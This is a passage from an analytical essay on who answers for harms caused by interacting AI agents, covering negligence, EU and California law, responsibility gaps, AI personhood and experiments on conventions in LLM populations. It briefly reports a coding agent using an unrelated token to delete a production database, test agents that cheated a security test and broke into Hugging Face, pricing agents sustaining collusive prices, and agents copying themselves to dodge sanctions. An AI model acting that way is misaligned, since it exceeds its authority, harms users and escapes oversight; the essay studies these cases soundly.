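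In a negligence claim, the guest must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable harm. The guest could sue the owner for never checking the settings, or Company X for never testing what happens when the tank heats up with the valve open. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. If the chance of a scald is 1 in 50,000 per guesthouse per year and the loss is €90,000, the expected loss is €1.80 a year. A company that leaves out an effective safety check costing €1 a year is negligent. If the only effective check costs €5, leaving it out isn't negligent, and the guest bears the whole loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care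 can't eliminate the risk.

Under strict liability, the guest must show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. Company X would still leave out the €5 check, since paying for accidents costs less, but the guest would get €90,000. The company's price would also have to cover €1.80 a year per guesthouse, and it might stop selling the agent where the agent isn't worth that much. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting or keeping dangerous animals, so legislators would probably have to extend it to agents. Krook proposes something similar in criminal law, with strict liability for users who run risks that are common knowledge and for developers whose systems cause public harm.

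Product liability lies in between. The guest must prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that Company X was careless. The guest can bring this claim against the provider, but against the guesthouse owner only if the owner has become a kind of manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the agent and then supplying it to others.

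### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the statute creates no new ground for suing, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

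This leaves much of the original problem unsolved. While the bill was being debated, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that courts may struggle with autonomous systems because liability often depends on foreseeability and blame. The guest would still have to prove both in a negligence claim. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence even without the statute.

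European Union law gives injured people more protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, and no contract can remove the injured person's claim.

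The guest must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because the guest would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the guest only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption that it exists. The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

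The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property used only for work or data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer has no claim under it if an agent empties their account by mistake. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their credentials will bear such losses themselves, as ActuIA reported in *Agents IA* (2026).

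A second EU law might have filled part of this gap. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help people sue under national rules based on fault. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission signalled it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It approved the withdrawal that July and published it in October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

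The argument has since reopened. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, and a fine paid to a public authority doesn't compensate the scalded guest.

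Two court rulings from 2026 placed responsibility on different parties. In June the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know AI can be wrong, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

Amazon had obtained an order that stopped the AI company Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order, reasoning that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The ruling concerned a preliminary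 order under computer hacking laws, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes a loss.

### The same accident with three companies

Now suppose the guesthouse owner asks Company X's agent to cut the heating bill, and that agent by itself finds an energy-saving agent from Company Y and passes it the job. Company Y's agent lets the tank cool and opens the valve fully, then asks a hygiene agent from Company Z to keep the tank free of bacteria. Company Z's agent heats the tank to 70°C, as it would in any building, and the shower scalds the guest. Only Company Y's agent had the valve setting, only Company Z's agent had the heating schedule, and the owner has never heard of either company.

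Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that liability rules assume a single agent and are hard to apply to a chain like this. In Srinivasan's view, vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and nobody authorised these. This overstates the difficulty, since employers regularly pay for acts they didn't authorise and would have forbidden. The harder problem is that the guesthouse owner didn't choose the agents from Companies Y and Z, which look more like independent contractors than employees, and people who hire contractors usually aren't liable for their carelessness. A court could reply that the owner allowed Company X's agent to delegate, and apply the rules for human agents who appoint subagents. But then it would have to decide how many steps down the chain that permission extends.

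A negligence claim fails if each company can show that its agent behaved reasonably given what it had access to. The guest's best argument is that reasonable care includes passing on safety information, so Company Y should have built its agent to report the open valve. But without a record of the messages, the guest can't tell whether the agent reported it. Strict liability would avoid the question of care, but legislators would have to decide whether it applies to running a guesthouse, coordinating agents or heating a tank.

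In American product liability, the component parts doctrine distinguishes the company that assembles a product from the companies that supply its parts. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts, whereas here an agent chose the "parts" while it was running. The EU directive has a similar problem. Company X is liable for defective components connected to its product if it authorised or consented to the connection, but making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. Company X would therefore probably be liable for a defective agent that it presents as part of its service, but perhaps not for one that its agent found on the open internet.

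The guest could still argue that one of the agents was itself defective. When courts applying the directive assess a product, they must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products used together with it. An agent that opens a valve fully and never warns other agents could be found defective on that basis.

Even if all three companies are liable, the loss has no natural division into shares. Company X's delegation, Company Y's valve setting and Company Z's heating were each necessary for the guest's injury, so asking what would have happened without each one attributes the whole €90,000 loss to each company. Formal methods can assign smaller shares, but they need a record of what happened. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at every handover between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. In the EU, such a requirement would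 have some legal effect, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging equipment required by law.

Failures involving several companies' systems have already caused losses. In April 2026, Brinsa recounts, a coding agent sold by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database. The EU directive wouldn't compensate a company in that position, because it covers only natural persons and excludes data used for work.

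### Letting the victim collect from any of them

Joint and several liability is one way to handle harm when the companies' shares of responsibility can't be separated. The victim can recover the whole loss from any of the liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves. They are better placed than the guest to do this because they have the contracts and whatever logs exist. The EU directive requires joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage.

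Suppose a court later puts the shares at 10% for Company X, 60% for Company Y and 30% for Company Z. The guest collects €90,000 from Company X, which then claims €54,000 from Company Y and €27,000 from Company Z. If everyone can pay, each ends up with its own share. If Company Y is bankrupt, the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule, with Company Y bankrupt | X pays | Z pays | Guest receives |
|---|---|---|---|
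| Each pays only its own share | €9,000 | €27,000 | €36,000 |
| Joint and several, guest collects from X | €63,000 | €27,000 | €90,000 |
| Joint and several, Y's share divided between X and Z in proportion | €22,500 | €67,500 | €90,000 |

Critics object that this overcharges minor contributors. In the second row, Company X pays seven times its share because it was solvent and easy to find. Victims will tend to sue the richest company in the chain, and small providers may avoid connecting their agents to anyone else's. Defenders reply that somebody has to bear a bankrupt company's share, and that it shouldn't be the guest, who contributed nothing to the accident. A company that expects to pay for its partners' failures also has a reason to choose its partners carefully, for instance by letting its agent delegate only to agents whose providers carry insurance.

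Legislators can compromise. Since 1986, California has generally made defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but liable only for their own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, but the injured person can still sue both.

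However, joint and several liability divides a loss only among parties that are already liable. If each company shows that its own agent was neither carelessly made nor defective, the guest gets nothing from any of them. One option Srinivasan suggests is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. In this example, the guest would always have someone to sue, but the presumption would fall on Company X, which has the smallest share.

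### A high price without an agreement

In the case of the three hardware shops, each shopkeeper is easy to identify, and so is the gain. In Lee's simulated market, customers pay 0.72 more per unit at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. But competition law usually requires an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between the firms. A firm that adapts to its rivals' prices on its own breaks neither rule, even if they all end up charging more.

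The shops' agents only reacted to posted prices, so the shopkeepers have probably broken no law. AB 316 only removes a defence, so it can't help the customers if the shopkeepers did nothing wrong. The EU product liability directive can't help them either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an overcharge.

The position changes if the agents can exchange messages and one proposes that they all hold their prices. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company answers for an outside contractor's collusion if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the contractor's anticompetitive aims, or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. A court could apply the same conditions to a shopkeeper whose agent strikes such a deal. As evidence accumulates that pricing agents can collude, shopkeepers will find it harder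 to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

California's AB 325, also in force since January 2026, targets pricing algorithms that two or more firms share, so it wouldn't necessarily reach the shops, which use agents from different providers. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms because of how they respond to rivals, whether or not there was any agreement. An authority could test an agent by feeding it altered prices and recording its reaction. Such a prohibition would make each shopkeeper answer for the agent they chose, but it would require a new rule and a way to tell a punishment from an ordinary competitive price cut. Telling them apart is difficult when the evidence about what sustains the high prices is disputed.

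### When blame falls on the nearest worker

Insisting that a human must answer can also lead to blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it. At the guesthouse, that person could be a night porter who clicked "approve" on a heating plan that showed neither the valve setting nor the other agents involved.

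One reply is that liability can fall on firms instead. Vicarious liability already works this way for human employees. The victim sues the employer, which has more money and more control over how people work. Under a rule that makes the deployer or provider pay, nobody has to find a guilty individual.

This reply works better for compensation than for blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Placing liability on "the deployer" can also create a crumple zone when the deployer is small. The guesthouse owner knew no more about the chain than the porter did, and a bank customer who lends an agent a password may understand even less. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that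 the remaining gaps in liability are especially large for model developers.

### Sorting agents as English law sorted animals

Instead of one rule for every agent, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose categories borrowed from medieval English animal law. As Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them:

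| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. A pit bull needs closer regulation, but its owner still answers for it. The law would largely tolerate foxes, but someone who deliberately released a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. Medieval communities killed wolves because they were dangerous and no one could control them.

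The proposal refines the view that someone must always answer by allowing for systems that may have nobody available to answer for them. Its categories can be hard to apply. Farrar's example of a wolf-like event is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents had an identifiable owner, so they were arguably escaped pit bulls rather than wolves. Each of the three agents at the guesthouse would look like a Pomeranian on its own, and the danger came only from combining them. Sorting agents one at a time would miss that danger unless the assessment also covered the other agents each was likely to meet.

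## The view that agents, or the group they form, can answer

Companies X, Y and Z might each show that they built their agent with care and that it had no defect, and the scalded guest would then collect nothing. Some philosophers and AI researchers respond that an agent could itself answer for the harm, or that a group of agents could if it is organised in the right way.

### Harm that nobody could control

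People can justly be held responsible only for what they controlled, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

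Machines that keep learning after they are sold don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings. The wait isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because errors are part of learning by trial and error. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

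Most language-model agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but another part of the argument applies to them. Matthias observed that as programmers lose influence over a machine, its operating environment gains influence over it. For agents with different owners, much of that environment consists of other companies' agents.

This is only one gap of four, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Their four kinds can be applied to the guesthouse:

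| Gap | What is missing | At the guesthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because they intended, foresaw or controlled the harm | No company could reasonably foresee what the three agents would do together |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why they acted as they did | The owner can't tell the guest why the water was so hot |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A health inspector can't say why the council's AI system rated the building safe |
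| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Company Y's engineers don't think it is their job to ask what other agents will do with the tank |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If an insurer pays the guest €90,000, the guest still has no explanation, and Company Y's engineers may carry on as before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are therefore wary of purely legal remedies, including legal personhood for machines.

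They also point out that responsibility gaps existed before learning machines. In 1980 Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. AI adds more contributors. For example, a partly automated car's crash may involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, a regulator and thousands of other drivers whose data trained the system. Someone harmed by a ministry or a company can at least turn to the organisation as a whole, but agents with different owners have no such organisation above them.

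### Are the gaps worth worrying about?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. He holds that a gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what a machine did and the machine's autonomy is the reason. If an engineer deploys a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, makes no effort to reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous it is. She is also to blame if she was reckless or wanted to hurt someone. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs says that nobody has specified when a machine's autonomy would excuse people in those cases.

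This also answers the worry that responsibility gaps encourage carelessness, because a company whose carelessness causes harm is responsible for it. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame, which is the idea behind strict liability.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, makes the opposite complaint about Königs, arguing that calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it matters, so a harmless gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody.

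Königs's argument is convincing for one machine and one engineer, who designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, but it deliberately leaves out the problem of many hands. Königs expects some of the conclusions to carry over to larger groups, but at the guesthouse the hard part is deciding what each company should have been careful about. If reasonable care covers only a company's own agent, all three companies can meet the standard and the guest still gets hurt. If it also covers the other agents that agent is likely to meet, one of the companies was probably negligent and there is no responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point against an earlier argument that some AI accidents are nobody's fault, which compared them with the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers know what reasonable care means for bridges, but what it means for AI is the point in dispute.

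### Personhood one duty at a time

A legal system could also make the agent itself a party that others can sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto develop this idea without asking whether AI systems are conscious or rational. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, just as a tenant farmer can have the right to grow crops in a field but not to sell it. An agent could likewise sign contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, even if no one believes it has feelings.

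Existing legal persons have very different bundles of rights and duties. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly so that people would owe it duties of care, as the local Māori had long held they did. A company can own property, make contracts and go to court, but it can't vote. Registration gives it a name and an address, so others can find it and send it a claim.

The bundle that Leibo and colleagues have in mind for an agent consists mostly of duties. The agent would need a stable identity that others could find, and it might need registered capital or insurance against the damage it could cause. As sanctions, a court could seize its funds, withdraw its right to trade or "arrest" its software. The rights would largely serve these duties. For example, an agent would have to be able to own money before a court could take any from it.

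Leibo and colleagues argue that the alternative, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner, would not always work because some agents will lose theirs. They describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers, runs for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Other owners may hide behind anonymous companies, and some agents may come from open-source code with contributors all over the world. Such an agent might have a lawful job, like settling disputes among other agents, which keep trusting it out of habit although the conditions it was built for have changed.

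The best argument for legal personhood comes from agents without owners, because the liability rules for people and companies all start by finding an owner. But personhood is also hardest to make work for these agents, since nobody remains to defend them in court, repair them or top up their funds.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore bring a case against the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship did something wrong. The authorities arrest the ship in port, and if the owner doesn't come forward to satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

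The ship precedent carries over in part, because a court can take an ownerless agent's money if it is in an account the court can reach. But a ship is valuable, hard to hide and impossible to copy, so an owner who wants it back has a strong reason to appear in court. An agent's software may be worth nothing to anyone else. The company precedent has a similar weakness, because a fine on a company hurts its shareholders and worries its directors, and an ownerless agent has no shareholders or directors.

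### An empty purse, a pointless punishment and a fresh copy

If an agent can answer for harm, its owner may no longer have to. Suppose Company X registers its heating agent as a legal person with €20,000, and a court can pursue only the agent. A guest who has lost €90,000 then gets €20,000. If the risk of a scald is still 1 in 50,000 a year, the company's expected annual cost per guesthouse falls from €1.80 to €0.40. It would then save money by skipping a €1 safety check that was worth paying for under full liability.

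One precedent that Leibo and colleagues cite has this flaw. In ancient Rome, an owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, the *peculium*, and was liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for agents that is large enough to cover the potential damage, and they would still pursue the agent's operator if it can be found. Personhood would then give the victim an additional defendant without removing any. Owners would still have a reason to disappear, because the victim could then collect only what the agent holds.

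Another objection is that punishment means nothing to a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that people can't hold an autonomous weapon responsible because they can't punish it. Leibo and colleagues answer that sanctions serve several purposes. Shutting down a faulty agent protects others whether or not the agent minds, and a penalty can correct an agent's behavior, much as training does. Leibo and colleagues also think a sanction may satisfy people's wish to see justice done.

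Deterrence is harder. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that agents with property have something to lose, so the threat of a fine can influence them. This works only if the agent behaves differently when its money is at risk, which is what Anagnou and Salge mean by a stake, and legal ownership doesn't guarantee that. An agent that does act to protect its money may also try to keep it where a court can't seize it.

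Even an agent with a stake could escape sanctions by copying itself under new credentials. This is harder for people, who can't easily shed their bodies or relationships. Company directors do something similar when they close an indebted firm and open a "phoenix company" without the debts. Leibo and colleagues propose permanent records that link each agent to its creator, so that a copy could inherit restrictions. They also propose that the few companies that train large models refuse service to sanctioned agents, but this fails if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download.

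They describe a second arrangement, loosely inspired by Confucian ethics, in which an agent can trade only as part of a recognised network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. If the agent causes harm, its supervisors may also face penalties, and a new copy of it would have to find others willing to take that risk. This makes copying less useful, but only if the supervisors have something to lose. Unless they are people or companies, they too will have no money to pay a penalty.

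### When a group is an agent

Sometimes an organisation seems more at fault than anyone in it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. As List recounts in *Group Responsibility* (2019), an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law required a guilty individual, and nobody bore responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List argues that the company itself should have borne that responsibility.

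List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it has a suitable structure. A shared effort isn't enough, so two people carrying a sofa downstairs remain two agents.

List uses a court with three judges to show how a group's judgement can differ from that of every member. A defendant is liable if and only if they did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each thinks that the defendant isn't liable. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes on the conditions separately will find the defendant liable, although no judge agrees with the verdict.

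Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility, since even a thermostat arguably meets the three conditions for agency. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adds three conditions for responsibility. The entity must be able to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, have access to the information it needs to judge its choices, and have control over those choices. A company can meet the first condition with an ethics committee that has the power to stop a project.

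List applies the same test to AI, reasoning that a company already resembles an AI system built out of people. In List's view, no AI system passed in 2021, but nothing in principle prevented one from passing. Today's language-model agents can discuss right and wrong at length, but that meets only half of the first requirement. An agent that apologises and then repeats the offence fails the other half.

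List would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they pass the test or if legal representatives, backed by assets or insurance where necessary, take over full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's proposal, objects that the moral requirement is too demanding and that regulators have other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that transferring responsibility fills the gap only if there are independent reasons to hold the group responsible.

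### Do agents with rival owners form a group?

Groups of AI agents usually don't pass List's test, which is whether an explanation needs to treat the group as a single agent. In one of Lee's simulated markets, two Gemini and two Claude agents charged almost exactly what a monopolist would. An economist could predict the price by treating the four as one firm, but the explanation doesn't need to, because each agent's reactions to the posted prices can account for the result. Looking at the agents separately also makes it easier to see why the price was much lower when each seller used a different model.

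The guesthouse agents are even further from being a group. They had different goals, and although they held all the information needed to foresee the accident between them, it was never combined.

Agents with different owners could still form a group. Suppose ten companies' purchasing agents pool their orders through a platform with a shared database, a voting rule and a reserve fund. The platform would have information, aims and a way to act on them. If it also checked every deal against a set of rules and blocked any that broke them, it would start to resemble the well-organised company that List has in mind. The mediator that Tewolde and colleagues describe is only partly like this, because it chooses for everyone who delegates to it but follows a fixed plan.

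Without such a structure, a victim has nobody to address. List would require the structure in advance, so that if the ferry company wasn't fit to be held responsible, the authorities should never have let it run a ferry. That works for a platform that needs a licence, but it does little about agents that find one another on the open internet, because no one applies for a licence on behalf of a group that forms in a few seconds.

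### Blame for failing to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970) that people can be to blame together even if they aren't an organized group. If strangers in a subway car watch one passenger kill another, and it is obvious that they could stop the attack together, they are to blame for not doing so. When the right action is less obvious, as when passers-by disagree about how to free someone from a collapsed building, they may be to blame for not forming a group that could decide.

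Held's view also determines whom to address. If a random collection of people is to blame, each person in it is, but an organised group can be to blame without every member being to blame, because the group acts through its way of deciding rather than directly through each member.

Some collections differ from the subway passengers. List describes pedestrians whose movements happen to combine into a stampede that nobody could have foreseen, and holds that nobody is responsible. Schmid, who defends a version of Held's position, holds that strangers can share the blame if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The guesthouse agents resemble the pedestrians because Company Z's agent had no sign that it needed to coordinate with anyone, and Company Y's agent had no information about the heating schedule.

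The providers are closer to the subway passengers. They know that their agents pass work to one another, and they could agree on a standard way to report hazards such as an open valve. If they don't, each of them arguably shares the blame for the missing standard, even if its own agent worked as intended. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the term "second-order responsibility" for a related idea, being responsible for no one being accountable. Providers also have addresses and bank accounts, so this version of group responsibility falls on companies that a victim can sue.

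However, a duty to organise is hard for competitors to fulfil. If the three shopkeepers notice that their agents are keeping prices high and meet to agree on lower ones, they risk breaking the law against price-fixing. Each would have to change their own agent without consulting the others, and would probably earn less as a result.

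## Do populations of AI agents form norms, and what decides which?

If agents could settle on a standard way to report an open valve by themselves, their providers wouldn't have to meet and agree on one. According to the emergence view, agents will do this when everyone gains by matching and nobody has to give anything up. Researchers have mostly tested this view with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name for something. The agents nearly always end up agreeing. Which name they agree on is largely luck in small groups, but in large groups it depends on the underlying model's biases, some of which don't show when a researcher tests one agent alone.

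### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built a population from 24 copies of one language model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent aimed to maximise its own score and could see a record of its last five interactions, including its partners' choices. It wasn't told who its partner was or that a population existed. The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that agents couldn't coordinate by picking whichever came first.

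The researchers ran the game with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one took over. Populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had a shared letter by round 15. A round has as many interactions as there are agents, so by then each agent had played about 30 times. Populations of 200 agents and populations that could choose from the whole alphabet reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

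The population can agree on a letter only because agents take into account more than their last interaction. In a version of the game with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. If an agent playing Q meets one playing M and both switch, the number of agents playing each letter stays the same. Agents that considered only their last interaction would therefore keep swapping letters without getting closer to agreement.

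### A preference that no single agent has

The earlier interactions also explain why some letters win more often than others. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, with an empty memory, to choose between Q and M, it chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 attempts, statistically indistinguishable from chance. After one interaction it chose M 48.7% of the time, which still showed no real preference.

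Agents first show a preference for M at their third choice. When an agent fails to match its partner, switches letters and fails again, it copies its latest partner's letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. An agent with no preference would copy both letters equally often. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of playing M at this point is 56%. More agents then succeed with M, and agents keep letters that have succeeded, so M's lead grows, and all 40 runs ended on M.

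This is a collective bias, a leaning that a group develops even though its members show none when tested alone. Its strength varied by model, and Claude populations ended on M in only 26 of 40 runs. The bias also appeared when random six-character strings replaced the two letters. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also developed a collective bias. A provider that checks its model with fresh, single-agent prompts would miss this kind of bias, because it depends on what is in the agents' memories.

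### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a committed minority, meaning agents that always act in one way whatever the others do, could replace an established letter. They started with a population in full agreement and added agents that always played the other letter. The numbers needed were:

| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
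|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations needed 67% of their agents to be committed, which is a majority. The threshold was about 25% in similar experiments with people and is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models.

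The exact percentages deserve little weight because each condition was run only ten times, or three for Llama 3, and for most models the minority had only 30 rounds to succeed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table is only a starting point for understanding today's agents. It does show that a convention's stability depends heavily on the model and on the convention itself.

Which norm a population adopts also depends on who deals with whom. In these experiments any agent could meet any other, whereas a marketplace's agent might deal with thousands of others and a small shop's agent with five. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents in networks where a few hubs had far more connections than the rest. The median committed minority needed to change a convention was 16% when its members had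 random positions, 35% when they had the least-connected positions, and only 3% when they had the hubs. A company that runs a hub could therefore have far more influence over a convention than its share of the agents would suggest.

### Did the models already know the ending?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents may have been reproducing a known result. The naming game is decades old, and language models' training data includes descriptions of it. If a model recognises the game and recalls that players end up agreeing, its behaviour would look the same as spontaneous agreement. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the experiment's instructions, it identified a coordination game, advised repeating any choice that had succeeded, and predicted rapid convergence on a single choice.

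They also argued that the rules make agreement almost automatic, because when agents match, they cut their lists of names down to the one that worked. That rule belongs to the classic mathematical version of the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues defended it as a standard part of the method, but under the instructions they published, each language model sees its recent failures as well as its successes and can pick any letter.

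In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the model had predicted agreement between two players. They asked several models whether the models were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. Sticking with the first letter that succeeds is good advice for two players, but in a population it would prevent agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters and none would give theirs up. To reach agreement, the agents must therefore have departed from the strategy the models recommend.

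The results with committed minorities are stronger evidence that the models were not just recalling a known outcome. A model doing that would keep the established letter, but a few agents that stuck to another letter could make whole populations drop it. Llama 3.1 also could not have learned from any text to abandon Q for M.

This reply rules out the idea that the models had memorised the outcome, but it doesn't show where their habits come from. Repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure are ordinary human habits, and the models probably learned them from human text. The origin of the habits hardly matters to a company that wants to predict which convention its agents will adopt. It matters more for the emergence view, which explains conventions by the agents' interactions with one another.

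Later work has weakened the explanation that agents agree in order to earn points. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), Tanaka removed the rewards from the game, and populations of language models still reached agreement. A model may instead tend to repeat whatever name is most common in its prompt.

### In a large group, the outcome is fixed in advance

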